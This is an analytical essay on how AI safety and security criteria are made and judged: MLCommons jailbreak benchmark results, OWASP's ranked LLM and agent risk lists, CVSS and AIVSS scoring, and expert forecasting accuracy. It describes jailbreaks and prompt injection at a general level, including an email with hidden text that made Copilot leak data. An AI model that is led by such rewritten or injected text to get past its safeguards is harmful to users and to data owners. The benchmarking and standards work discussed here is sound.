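The benchmark also measures hazards rather than risks. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm. A model that refuses all 1,000 weapons prompts might still be able to help someone who gets past its refusals. A good grade can't show that a model is below the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, because most of those thresholds concern what a model can do.

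There is still a good case for starting with products. Vidgen and colleagues point out that there are almost no uses in which a model should justify violence or provide child abuse material, so developers, buyers and regulators can accept a test for these as a minimum. Conversations are hard to test automatically because each new prompt has to respond to the model's previous answer. Ghosh and colleagues add that a list of hazards must be simple, because it is useful only if many organisations adopt it. A group that had started by trying to agree on an acceptable risk of catastrophe might well have published nothing by now. Buyers may, however, treat the grade as a judgement of overall safety, although Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

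### The Jailbreak Benchmark

A chatbot that refuses a plain harmful request may comply when someone rewrites it to get around the chatbot's safeguards, a technique called a jailbreak. MLCommons published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight AI systems the same harmful requests in plain and rewritten form. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for rewritten ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the researchers call the Resilience Gap.

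The benchmark covers only single text prompts, not conversations, images or AI agents that use tools. Maple and colleagues dropped specialized advice because the standard requires only a disclaimer there, which someone deliberately breaking a system's safeguards will ignore. They tested only systems with downloadable weights, which let MLCommons control who stores the prompts and avoided terms of service that may prohibit such tests. As a result, the benchmark leaves out the leading closed models and includes OpenAI and Google only through models that they give away. A single organisation can choose differently, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards reliably.

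Maple and colleagues selected the most downloaded models in one hosting company's catalogue, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Members with a stake in the outcome would find this rule harder to influence than the selection for AILuminate's first results, which gave sponsoring companies the option of being included. But the researchers lost two of the ten selected systems when the hosting company changed its catalogue, which left an uneven set of three small systems and five large ones.

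If all eight systems count equally, the overall increase comes almost entirely from the three small ones. Their gap averaged about 21 points, so the five large systems must have averaged about zero, since (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5. The size classes are also debatable, because the limit for small systems was 31 billion parameters, yet Gemma 4 31B counted as large. It was one of three large systems that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. If it had counted as small, the average gap for small systems would have been about 16 points or less.

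It is unclear why those three systems did better under attack. They may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or the automated judge may have graded their answers incorrectly. According to MLCommons, all 39 models in an earlier round of its tests did worse under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues considered only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 systems in a preliminary test, and then favoured those that most systems had handled safely, so the 11.08% figure does not estimate how often harmful requests succeed in ordinary use. Two reviewers picked 24 of these requests for each hazard, which gave 192 answers per hazard from eight systems before the attacks. Violent crimes had the largest gap, with unsafe answers rising from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the 1.56% represents only three answers.

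### Errors in the automated judge

A set of language models judged whether the answers were safe. Maple and colleagues checked the models' judgments against human labels for 859 answers. Together, the models passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark results as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers everywhere, it would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe even for perfectly safe systems, but it reported only 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than typical ones, or contained fewer plain refusals. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results, and the true share of unsafe answers could be noticeably higher or lower than 18.65%. The human labels are uncertain too, because nine people labelled the first 40 answers but only one person labelled each of the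 rest.

Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the percentages as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. This is plausible if the judge makes the same mistakes for every system, but they acknowledge that its errors could vary with the attack, the hazard or the system. The reference is also fragile because it is the middle of the panel's three accessible systems, ranked by their scores on plain requests.

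The researchers found another error only after running the tests. They had used one of the small systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help generate the prompts for one attack and to choose the most effective settings for the attacks. Both uses could exaggerate its gap. They kept the system in the results and calculated that removing the attack it had helped generate would not change its grade.

### Consultation before publication

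MLCommons sent working group members and outside experts the preliminary results and a plan for what to publish. Developers received 14 days' notice. They could keep their system's name out of the results only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

The consultation affected what MLCommons published. Child-safety experts advised that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. A member organisation proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted the condition but couldn't meet it, partly because the judge gives only yes-or-no answers with no measure of confidence. It therefore published only averages across systems for every hazard. It expects to publish the results on child sexual exploitation in a later version.

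The condition is statistically sound. If a system gives one unsafe answer to 24 plain requests, its rate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 21%, even before allowing for the judge's mistakes. The condition also spares developers an embarrassing comparison. Buyers can't tell from the published results which of the eight systems is most likely to help with a weapon, and the child-safety organisations that wanted to know about abuse material can't yet compare the systems on that either.

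### Agreement among fewer members

The Frontier Model Forum needs agreement from far fewer parties. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that it is an industry-supported nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If each of six members had a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, there would be a 74% chance that none objected. The Forum has been productive, with 18 issue briefs from October 2023 to July 2026 listed on its *Publications* page.

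Small groups can still avoid difficult questions. For a December 2024 brief on biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum drew on experts from member firms and outside researchers to build what it called a preliminary consensus. The brief sorts tests into three methods, such as benchmarks and controlled studies, and four subject areas, such as hazardous biological knowledge. It doesn't specify which tests a company must run or which results are too dangerous, so a company can accept the classification without changing anything it does.

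Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also describes agreement that already existed. It identifies an "emerging consensus" because companies' safety frameworks had converged on one threshold, the point at which a model gives significant help to people without expertise. The consensus excludes the further thresholds that some frameworks contain. If one company adopts a stricter threshold, the shared standard stays the same until others follow. The Forum, a group of six companies, reasonably calls for inclusive public discussion of how to trade risks against benefits in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

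The Forum's latest draft, from November 2026, rates the severity of jailbreaks for cyberattacks with four scores from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains. The most important score measures how much ability an attacker gains beyond what other models and tools already offer. The Forum has thus taken a position on a disputed question by choosing a moving baseline over a fixed one, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools catch up. Weak safeguards at one company could also lower the rating of a jailbreak at another, since an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains nothing. The draft is open for comment until 21 December.

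Governments have also found it easier to agree on methods than on limits. The international network's guidance and the preliminary consensus from the San Diego meeting both cover how to test. Shared methods make it easier for one country's institute to repeat another's work, but each government must still decide what result is acceptable.

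## Open votes and public comment

An open vote removes the veto that consensus gives each member, and it allows people who can't attend weekly meetings to take part. The best-known AI security criteria made this way come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that reads a company's email. A separate list covers AI agents.

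### Who proposes and who votes

OWASP welcomes contributions from anyone through an online wiki. For its first list of AI threats, in 2023, OWASP counted nearly 500 experts, just over 125 of them active contributors. They proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then refined each entry and put it out for public review.

The next edition, dated 2025, began with a survey that drew more than 100 responses. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Mello quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that many respondents came from companies interested in the project, many of them AI security start-ups. People with a product to sell have a commercial reason to vote that most software users lack.

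In June 2024 a newsletter from OWASP (2024) listed 34 candidate risks and gave readers a link to the ballot. Several overlapped, including two about leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and two about attackers who use up computing resources. Overlap can distort a vote. If 40 people worry about exhausted resources but split evenly between two versions, each version gets 20 votes and loses to a risk that worries 25 people.

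Organisers can fix this by merging candidates, but then they decide part of the outcome themselves. In its July newsletter (2024), OWASP scheduled merging and selection between the first vote and the ranking. The newsletter's editor suggested dividing system prompt leaks among three existing entries, but the final list included them as a separate entry, in seventh place.

OWASP's October newsletter (2024) asked readers to choose their ten "favorites" from the twelve candidates on the final ballot. Picking ten out of twelve amounts to choosing two to leave out. If 100 voters all think one risk is the worst of the twelve and another is the tenth worst, both get 100 votes on a ballot that records only their choices. Such a ballot can decide which risks make the list, but it provides little information about their order. Voters also had to decide for themselves whether "favorites" meant the most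 damaging risks, the most common ones or the most interesting.

A different group of volunteers can give a very different answer. In Gartner's online poll *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, 169 people said which of the 2023 entries worried them most for the immediate future. Insecure output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) got 40%. Prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, came seventh with 13%, although it has been first in every edition of OWASP's list. The two polls' questions were not identical. Neither poll drew a random sample, so collecting more votes would not show which group is closer to the views of security practitioners in general.

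### Checking the vote against incidents

The project had wanted better evidence for some time. *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (Guilherme Junior, 2024) invited security professionals, organisations and researchers to send in datasets using a standard template. But Wilson told Mello that the descriptions in public vulnerability records were poorly suited to the risks of language models. He explained that a program either has a certain database flaw or doesn't, whereas every language model accepts untrusted text, so the question is how vulnerable that makes it.

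For the 2026 edition, the project again shared an open survey link (OWASP, 2026), and this time it also had enough incident data to use in the ranking. According to the security firm ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they consider the list a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

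The table shows the rankings in all three editions. Where an entry changed its name, the 2023 column uses the closest earlier one.

| Risk (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
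| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Two entries from 2023, insecure plugin design and model theft, had disappeared by 2025. The 2026 edition changed the order but kept the same ten subjects. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose to third as companies moved from chatbots to agents.

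The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

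The ranking depends on how votes and incidents are put on the same scale, as well as on the 75% weight given to the vote. One option is to average the ranks. Invicti reports that sensitive information disclosure was the only entry on which the two sources fully agreed. If it ranked second in both, its weighted average is 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its weighted average is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and it would have lost first place.

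Averaging percentages could keep prompt injection ranked above information disclosure. Suppose 90% of voters chose prompt injection and 60% chose information disclosure, while the two risks accounted for 2% and 20% of incidents. With votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, their scores would be 68 and 50. With this method, incidents also have less influence than their weight suggests, because their percentages are spread over more than ten categories and most are small.

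OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections in a public database to security teams fighting them hard, so that fewer attacks succeed. This is plausible, but few attempts or poor reporting could also produce a low count. Records of blocked attacks, or tests that measure how often an injection succeeds against a typical product, would be better evidence than incident counts.

The misinformation count gives a false answer that embarrassed someone the same weight as the theft of customer records, and a database of AI harms will naturally collect such answers. Invicti argues, however, that voters may be thinking of chatbots that mislead a reader, when a false answer inside an agent can now trigger a harmful action. If so, the incident data corrected for an outdated belief among voters, and moving misinformation up by only two places was cautious.

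A rank is also relative to the other risks on the list, so it is a poor measure of danger. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even as its definition grew to include new kinds of attack. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. Its lower rank is therefore not a reason to stop testing for it.

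It is hard to judge how representative the vote was. OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds" of experts and announces that the project has passed 30,000 members, but does not give the number of votes. The 30,000 are LinkedIn followers, so the figure is weak evidence of who filled in the survey.

### Review without a vote

OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, after a year of drafts and comments. OWASP (2025) mentions more than 100 contributors, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), mentions hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. Neither source describes a vote. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), names some of the organisations consulted, including the British cyber agency NCSC, JPMorgan, Airbus, Microsoft and the pest-control company Rentokil. It also lists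 an expert review board of 11 people, at least six of whom work for companies that sell AI or security products.

Reviewers can give reasons, which a ballot doesn't collect, but the editors decide which reasons to accept. The number of comments doesn't show how many distinct objections there are or how serious they are. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name real cases for six of them. In one, hidden text in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data. For the other four, including false signals that spread from one agent to the next, they describe the danger without naming an incident. Including such risks is reasonable in a field this new, but a reader can't tell from the ranking which entries are based on experience and which on foresight.

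### From a list to a test plan

A top-ten list gives testers a scope, but no tasks, scoring rule or pass mark. In March 2026, SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Texas, supplied these for AI firewalls, which sit between users and a model and try to block attacks. It planned to test up to 20 vendors' products with 32 scenarios aligned with OWASP's list and with a catalogue of attacks on AI (SecureIQLab, 2026). It pays for the tests itself and states that vendors have no influence on them.

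Eight scenarios test the model's inputs, including prompt injections written as text or hidden in other media. Thirteen test its outputs, such as leaked data and invented citations, and three test the documents it retrieves. The other eight contain harmless messages that a firewall should let through, such as a quotation of malicious text.

The harmless messages matter because a firewall that blocked and logged everything would pass all 24 attack scenarios. It would fail the harmless messages, but if every scenario counted equally, it would still score 75% while making the chatbot useless. The laboratory also penalises products that stop an attack without alerting anyone, because the security team can't investigate. That criterion reflects the daily work of security teams and does not follow from a list of risks.

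The scenarios touch on nine of the ten entries in the 2025 list, all except the supply chain, which ranks third. The omission makes sense because a firewall that inspects messages can't tell whether someone tampered with the model before the company installed it. But a buyer who sees that a product was tested with an "OWASP-aligned" method might assume it protects against all ten risks.

The number of scenarios also sets weights that nobody voted on. When each scenario counts equally, the output scenarios make up 54% of the attack score and the retrieval scenarios 13%, regardless of how the risks they cover are ranked. The plan was also soon out of date. SecureIQLab scheduled active testing from 18 May and results for August, the same month OWASP replaced the list. The new edition widened "system prompt leakage" to include any hidden material given to the model, such as descriptions of its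 tools, so a product could pass the earlier test and still leak material that the current criterion covers.

### Turning comparisons into a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. A rater describes the flaw by choosing among set options, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. Earlier versions calculated the score using a formula with fixed weights. Version 4, released in 2023, uses experts' comparisons instead. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, describes the change in its version 4 specification.

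The options in version 4 allow about 15 million combinations, far too many to compare. The developers therefore grouped them into classes by five features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| How easily an attacker can reach the flaw | 3 |
| How complex the attack is | 2 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system, and how much its owner needs that system | 5 |
| Harm to other systems | 3 |
| Whether attackers already have a working exploit | 3 |

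This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 classes. Experts compared examples from different classes, and the developers used the answers to calculate a ranking from least to most severe. They then asked experts where to divide the ranking into low, medium, high and critical, so that the labels would stay compatible with the previous version. They fitted the classes into the scores available under each label. "Critical", for example, has only 11 possible scores, from 9.0 to 10.0. The developers used a small adjustment to separate flaws within the same class, and meant it to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ordering.

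The procedure avoids several faults of a popular vote. Experts were asked explicitly about the severity of described flaws instead of naming favourites, and anyone can apply the resulting table to a flaw the experts never saw. But the order depends on who made the comparisons, and the distances between scores depend partly on how many classes had to fit under each label. Two raters who describe the same flaw differently will also get different scores. CVSS measures severity alone, so a flaw that nobody is likely to exploit can score 9.

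Flaws in AI agents fit the scheme badly, because the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts with a CVSS score and adds information about the agent. In version 0.5, from 2025, the rater gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features, such as autonomy, use of tools and memory. The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent points) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

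The multiplier is 1 when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and slightly lower otherwise. If attackers are exploiting a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 in an agent with 5 points, the AIVSS score is (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.0. The same flaw in ordinary software would score 9.0, so adding a moderately autonomous agent appears to make the flaw less severe. Only an agent with more than 9 points would raise the score. The formula can still help compare flaws in different agents, but a security team that put AIVSS and CVSS scores in one queue would probably repair some agents too late.

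The ten features also count equally, which implies that a tool that can move money adds as much danger as a memory of earlier conversations. The developers of CVSS used comparisons to find out which differences experts considered important. Paired comparisons between agents could test whether the ten features should count equally.

### Comments on government drafts

Governments usually write a draft and then ask the public to comment on it. Between May and August 2024, the British government invited views on a draft code of practice for the cyber security of AI and received 123 responses. In its January 2025 reply, it reported that 80% of respondents supported its plan to issue a voluntary code and use it as the basis for an international standard.

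The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as a single consultant. Respondents to such consultations have usually followed the subject already, and nobody knows how those who didn't respond would have answered.

The reasons given in comments can matter more than how many respondents agree. The draft contained 12 principles covering a system's design, development, deployment and maintenance. The code published after the consultation added a thirteenth, on safely disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. This fills a gap, because a company that retires a model may leave copies of it, or of private training data, on an unmonitored server. A single respondent could have pointed this out, and the point would have been valid even if the other 122 had been satisfied with the draft.

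The European standards body ETSI then built a standard on the code, with the same 13 principles. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list for agents, wrote an implementation guide for the code that also became part of ETSI's work. His slides describe him as OWASP's lead in a consortium run by NIST, and NIST's Apostol Vassilev sits on the review board for the agents list. People who know several sets of criteria are helpful, but because of this overlap, agreement between OWASP, the British code and ETSI does not amount to three independent opinions.

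NIST's consultations have changed its drafts as well. Its first draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, appeared in July 2024 and drew comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on a model's marginal risk, which is measured against a baseline that moves as existing tools change. It also gave more detail on evaluations and more support for developers who release their models' weights. Developers of open models had an obvious interest in a moving baseline, but that has no bearing on whether the argument for it is sound.

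Commenting on the later draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, requires a different kind of expertise. Commenters need to know how prompts, tools and repeated runs affect a score, rather than what attackers do. A vote count would be especially unhelpful here, because if fifty security managers approve a method and one statistician shows that it underestimates the error, NIST should listen to the statistician. Public comment lets officials weigh arguments but doesn't oblige them to. Readers can check whether officials did so only by comparing the drafts with the comments.

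Practitioners have no public draft to correct if they think the US government's framework for testing new models before release overlooks a common attack. An executive order of June 2026 called for this voluntary framework, under which the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before the public does. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose information about it. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train a model on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to disclosing who chose the criteria or what sort of result would delay a release.

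### When criteria conflict

Open processes are easy to start, so there are now many of them. OWASP's 2026 list for language models has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, three of these come from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, three from OWASP itself, two from NIST and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. A company that wants to test its chatbot may find that each framework divides the same risks differently.

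In April 2026, seven organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to deal with this problem. The members are OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the training company SANS, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The group grew out of a meeting that OWASP's AI Exchange, which is separate from the top-ten lists, held with SANS. Rob T. Lee of SANS said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect.

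The announcement cites in support a survey in which 60% of organisations reported lacking the skills to defend themselves and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. These figures concern skills and don't show that conflicting guidance caused any of the breaches. The guidance does conflict, though, given how loosely writers on AI use words such as "hazard" and "risk".

MOSAIC's members intend to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk, share their plans, and use a common taxonomy to link matching terms and controls across their documents. They do not plan to write another framework. Any "mature initiative" on AI security may join. The links should save practitioners a lot of work, especially those who must show an auditor that one test satisfies several standards.

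Linking documents will not resolve differences between their requirements. One standard might accept a product that blocks 95% of prompt injections, while another requires that a successful injection can't reach customer data. A taxonomy can show that both concern the same risk, but the tester still has to choose between them or run both tests. MOSAIC's founders wanted to avoid new committees and procedures. That probably made it easier for seven organisations to agree in a single afternoon, but it also means nobody is responsible for deciding which requirement takes precedence.

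## How accurate and repeatable practitioners' judgements are

Panels, consortia and open votes all combine individual judgements, so their results can't be much better than those judgements unless people's errors cancel out. Researchers have compared experts' predictions about AI with what later happened, and have checked whether security professionals who rate the same flaw give it the same severity. Neither check covers judgements that are right when a panel makes them but wrong by the time somebody applies them.

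### Predictions compared with results

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts for predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those whose answers are now known. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

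| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so one good guess about that would have improved all four forecasts. The experts also expected faster progress in clean technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters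 predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have been more optimistic about technology in general, which helped their forecasts about AI but not those about clean technology.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on rare events that do not happen and quantities that change slowly, which were the subject of many questions.

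AI has also surprised biologists. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought that would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The experts' own answers therefore implied that the 0.3% estimate was out of date within months of the survey.

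### A proof that came early

Mathematics provides a more dramatic case, although the question's wording complicates it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2038.

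On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof came more than ten years before the date at which the panel's answers imply a 50% chance.

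The panel's low figure for 2027 may still prove correct. LEAP counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute did, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to put the chance by 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The institute could recognise the new proof before the end of 2030, but International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize. It is therefore unclear how much of the panel's caution came from underestimating AI and how much from accounting for LEAP's rule.

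Panellists with high estimates often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The chief executive was referring to a different problem and had a company to promote, but his forecast of the timing was much closer. An organiser who excluded everyone with a commercial interest would have lost some of the best information available.

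Even forecasting specialists can misreport what experts were asked. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert would give the same answer whether certain that 23% of colleagues would choose it or only guessing. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text, but someone who had used the first version to set a threshold would have relied on a probability the experts hadn't given.

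### Overestimating practical help

The errors run in both directions. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use several language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

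| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but gave the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them. The superforecasters came first and the virologists last in more than 75% of resamples, so this order is likely but not certain.

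The trial was also small. Its percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people in one group and four among 77 in the other. For the group with four successes, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The forecast of 12% for the group with five successes was within the range that chance could explain.

An organiser who wants to know how dangerous a model is cares most about the difference between the two columns, which is the change that the model causes. The virologists look better by that measure, because their medians imply that language models would add 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample. Their main mistake was about novices, and their estimate of what the models would add was hardly worse than the superforecasters'. A panel's accuracy can therefore depend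 on whether the organiser asks for a success rate or for the change that a model causes.

Together, the two biology studies pose a problem for anyone who sets thresholds. AI reached the virologists' level on a written test years earlier than most experts expected, yet models from the same year gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. Experts who had treated the test as a sign of practical danger would have expected the score too late and probably overestimated how much AI would help beginners. However, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't measure how much today's much stronger models help, or how much any model helps people with training.

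### Rating the same flaw twice

Security professionals rate software flaws every day, so researchers can test their consistency without waiting years. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each rated four security problems using version 3.1, the current version at the time. It has eight metrics, such as how an attacker reaches the flaw.

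About 70% of the participants decided that an attacker could exploit a flaw in Google's Chrome browser over a network, and 30% that the attack was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which a victim triggers by opening a malicious document, about 60% chose local and 40% network. Two participants picked at random would agree about 58% of the time on the Chrome flaw (0.7² + 0.3²) and about 52% of the time on the Acrobat flaw, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

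Such a disagreement may or may not change the severity rating, depending on the other answers. For example, a flaw may be easy to exploit, require the victim to open something, and then give the attacker full control of the program. It scores 7.8 if the attack is local and 8.8 if it comes over a network, both of which are "high". If the rater also decides that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, the network score rises to 9.6, which is "critical". Eight of 18 experienced users in a preliminary survey called this last metric, Scope, difficult to evaluate.

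Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same problems again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Each person rated four problems, so this figure presumably counts anyone who changed at least one rating. If every rating was equally likely to change, independently of the others, then about 25% of the ratings changed (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%). That is a lot for problems whose descriptions had stayed the same. When someone puts the same flaw in two different categories, at least one of the answers must be wrong, so a 25% rate of change means that at least an eighth of the ratings across both rounds were wrong.

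Ordinary work is probably more consistent than the study suggests. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had called problematic, and participants had only short descriptions to work from. In everyday use, an average of about ten people work on an evaluation, which should catch some mistakes. But an older survey they cite also found considerable disagreement, even though most of the flaws participants evaluated were chosen at random. In that survey, 38% of 384 participants' evaluations differed in severity from those in the official US database.

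More experience does not seem to solve the problem. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the metrics than with the people using them. An earlier experiment found that accuracy improved with experience, but even the security experts' scores varied widely. Better instructions might help more, since 30% of the users had never read the CVSS documentation. In the survey, 85% of users called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still considered it useful.

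A more recent exercise produced much closer agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One person scored the threats with AIVSS, the scoring system for AI agents that builds on CVSS, and eight others from universities and industry repeated the scoring after two practice examples. Their answers led to the same severity category as the first person's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

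The practice examples may well have helped, but the comparison with the CVSS survey is loose because the raters, the threats and the scoring rules were all different. The arithmetic may also have hidden some disagreement, because version 0.5 of AIVSS halves any difference in CVSS scores. Two raters 2 points apart on CVSS end up 1 point apart on AIVSS, and severity categories are wide enough that many differences of that size leave both scores in the same category.

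### Why agreement proves little

The eight raters could all have matched the first person and still been wrong, because the first person's scores were only one more opinion. Likewise, a Delphi study can show at most that a panel of qualified people agree after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Most of the experts in the virology survey agreed that AI would not match a top team until after 2030, and they were wrong.

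Adding people helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r* and all the errors are equally large on average, the typical error of the mean of *n* experts is

√(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

times that of one expert. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts reduce the error by 26%, and a thousand reduce it by only 29%. Experts who read the same papers and use the same models are likely to share many errors. Recruiting from different professions may not help as much as organisers hope. *Introducing LEAP* found that only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a significant difference, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

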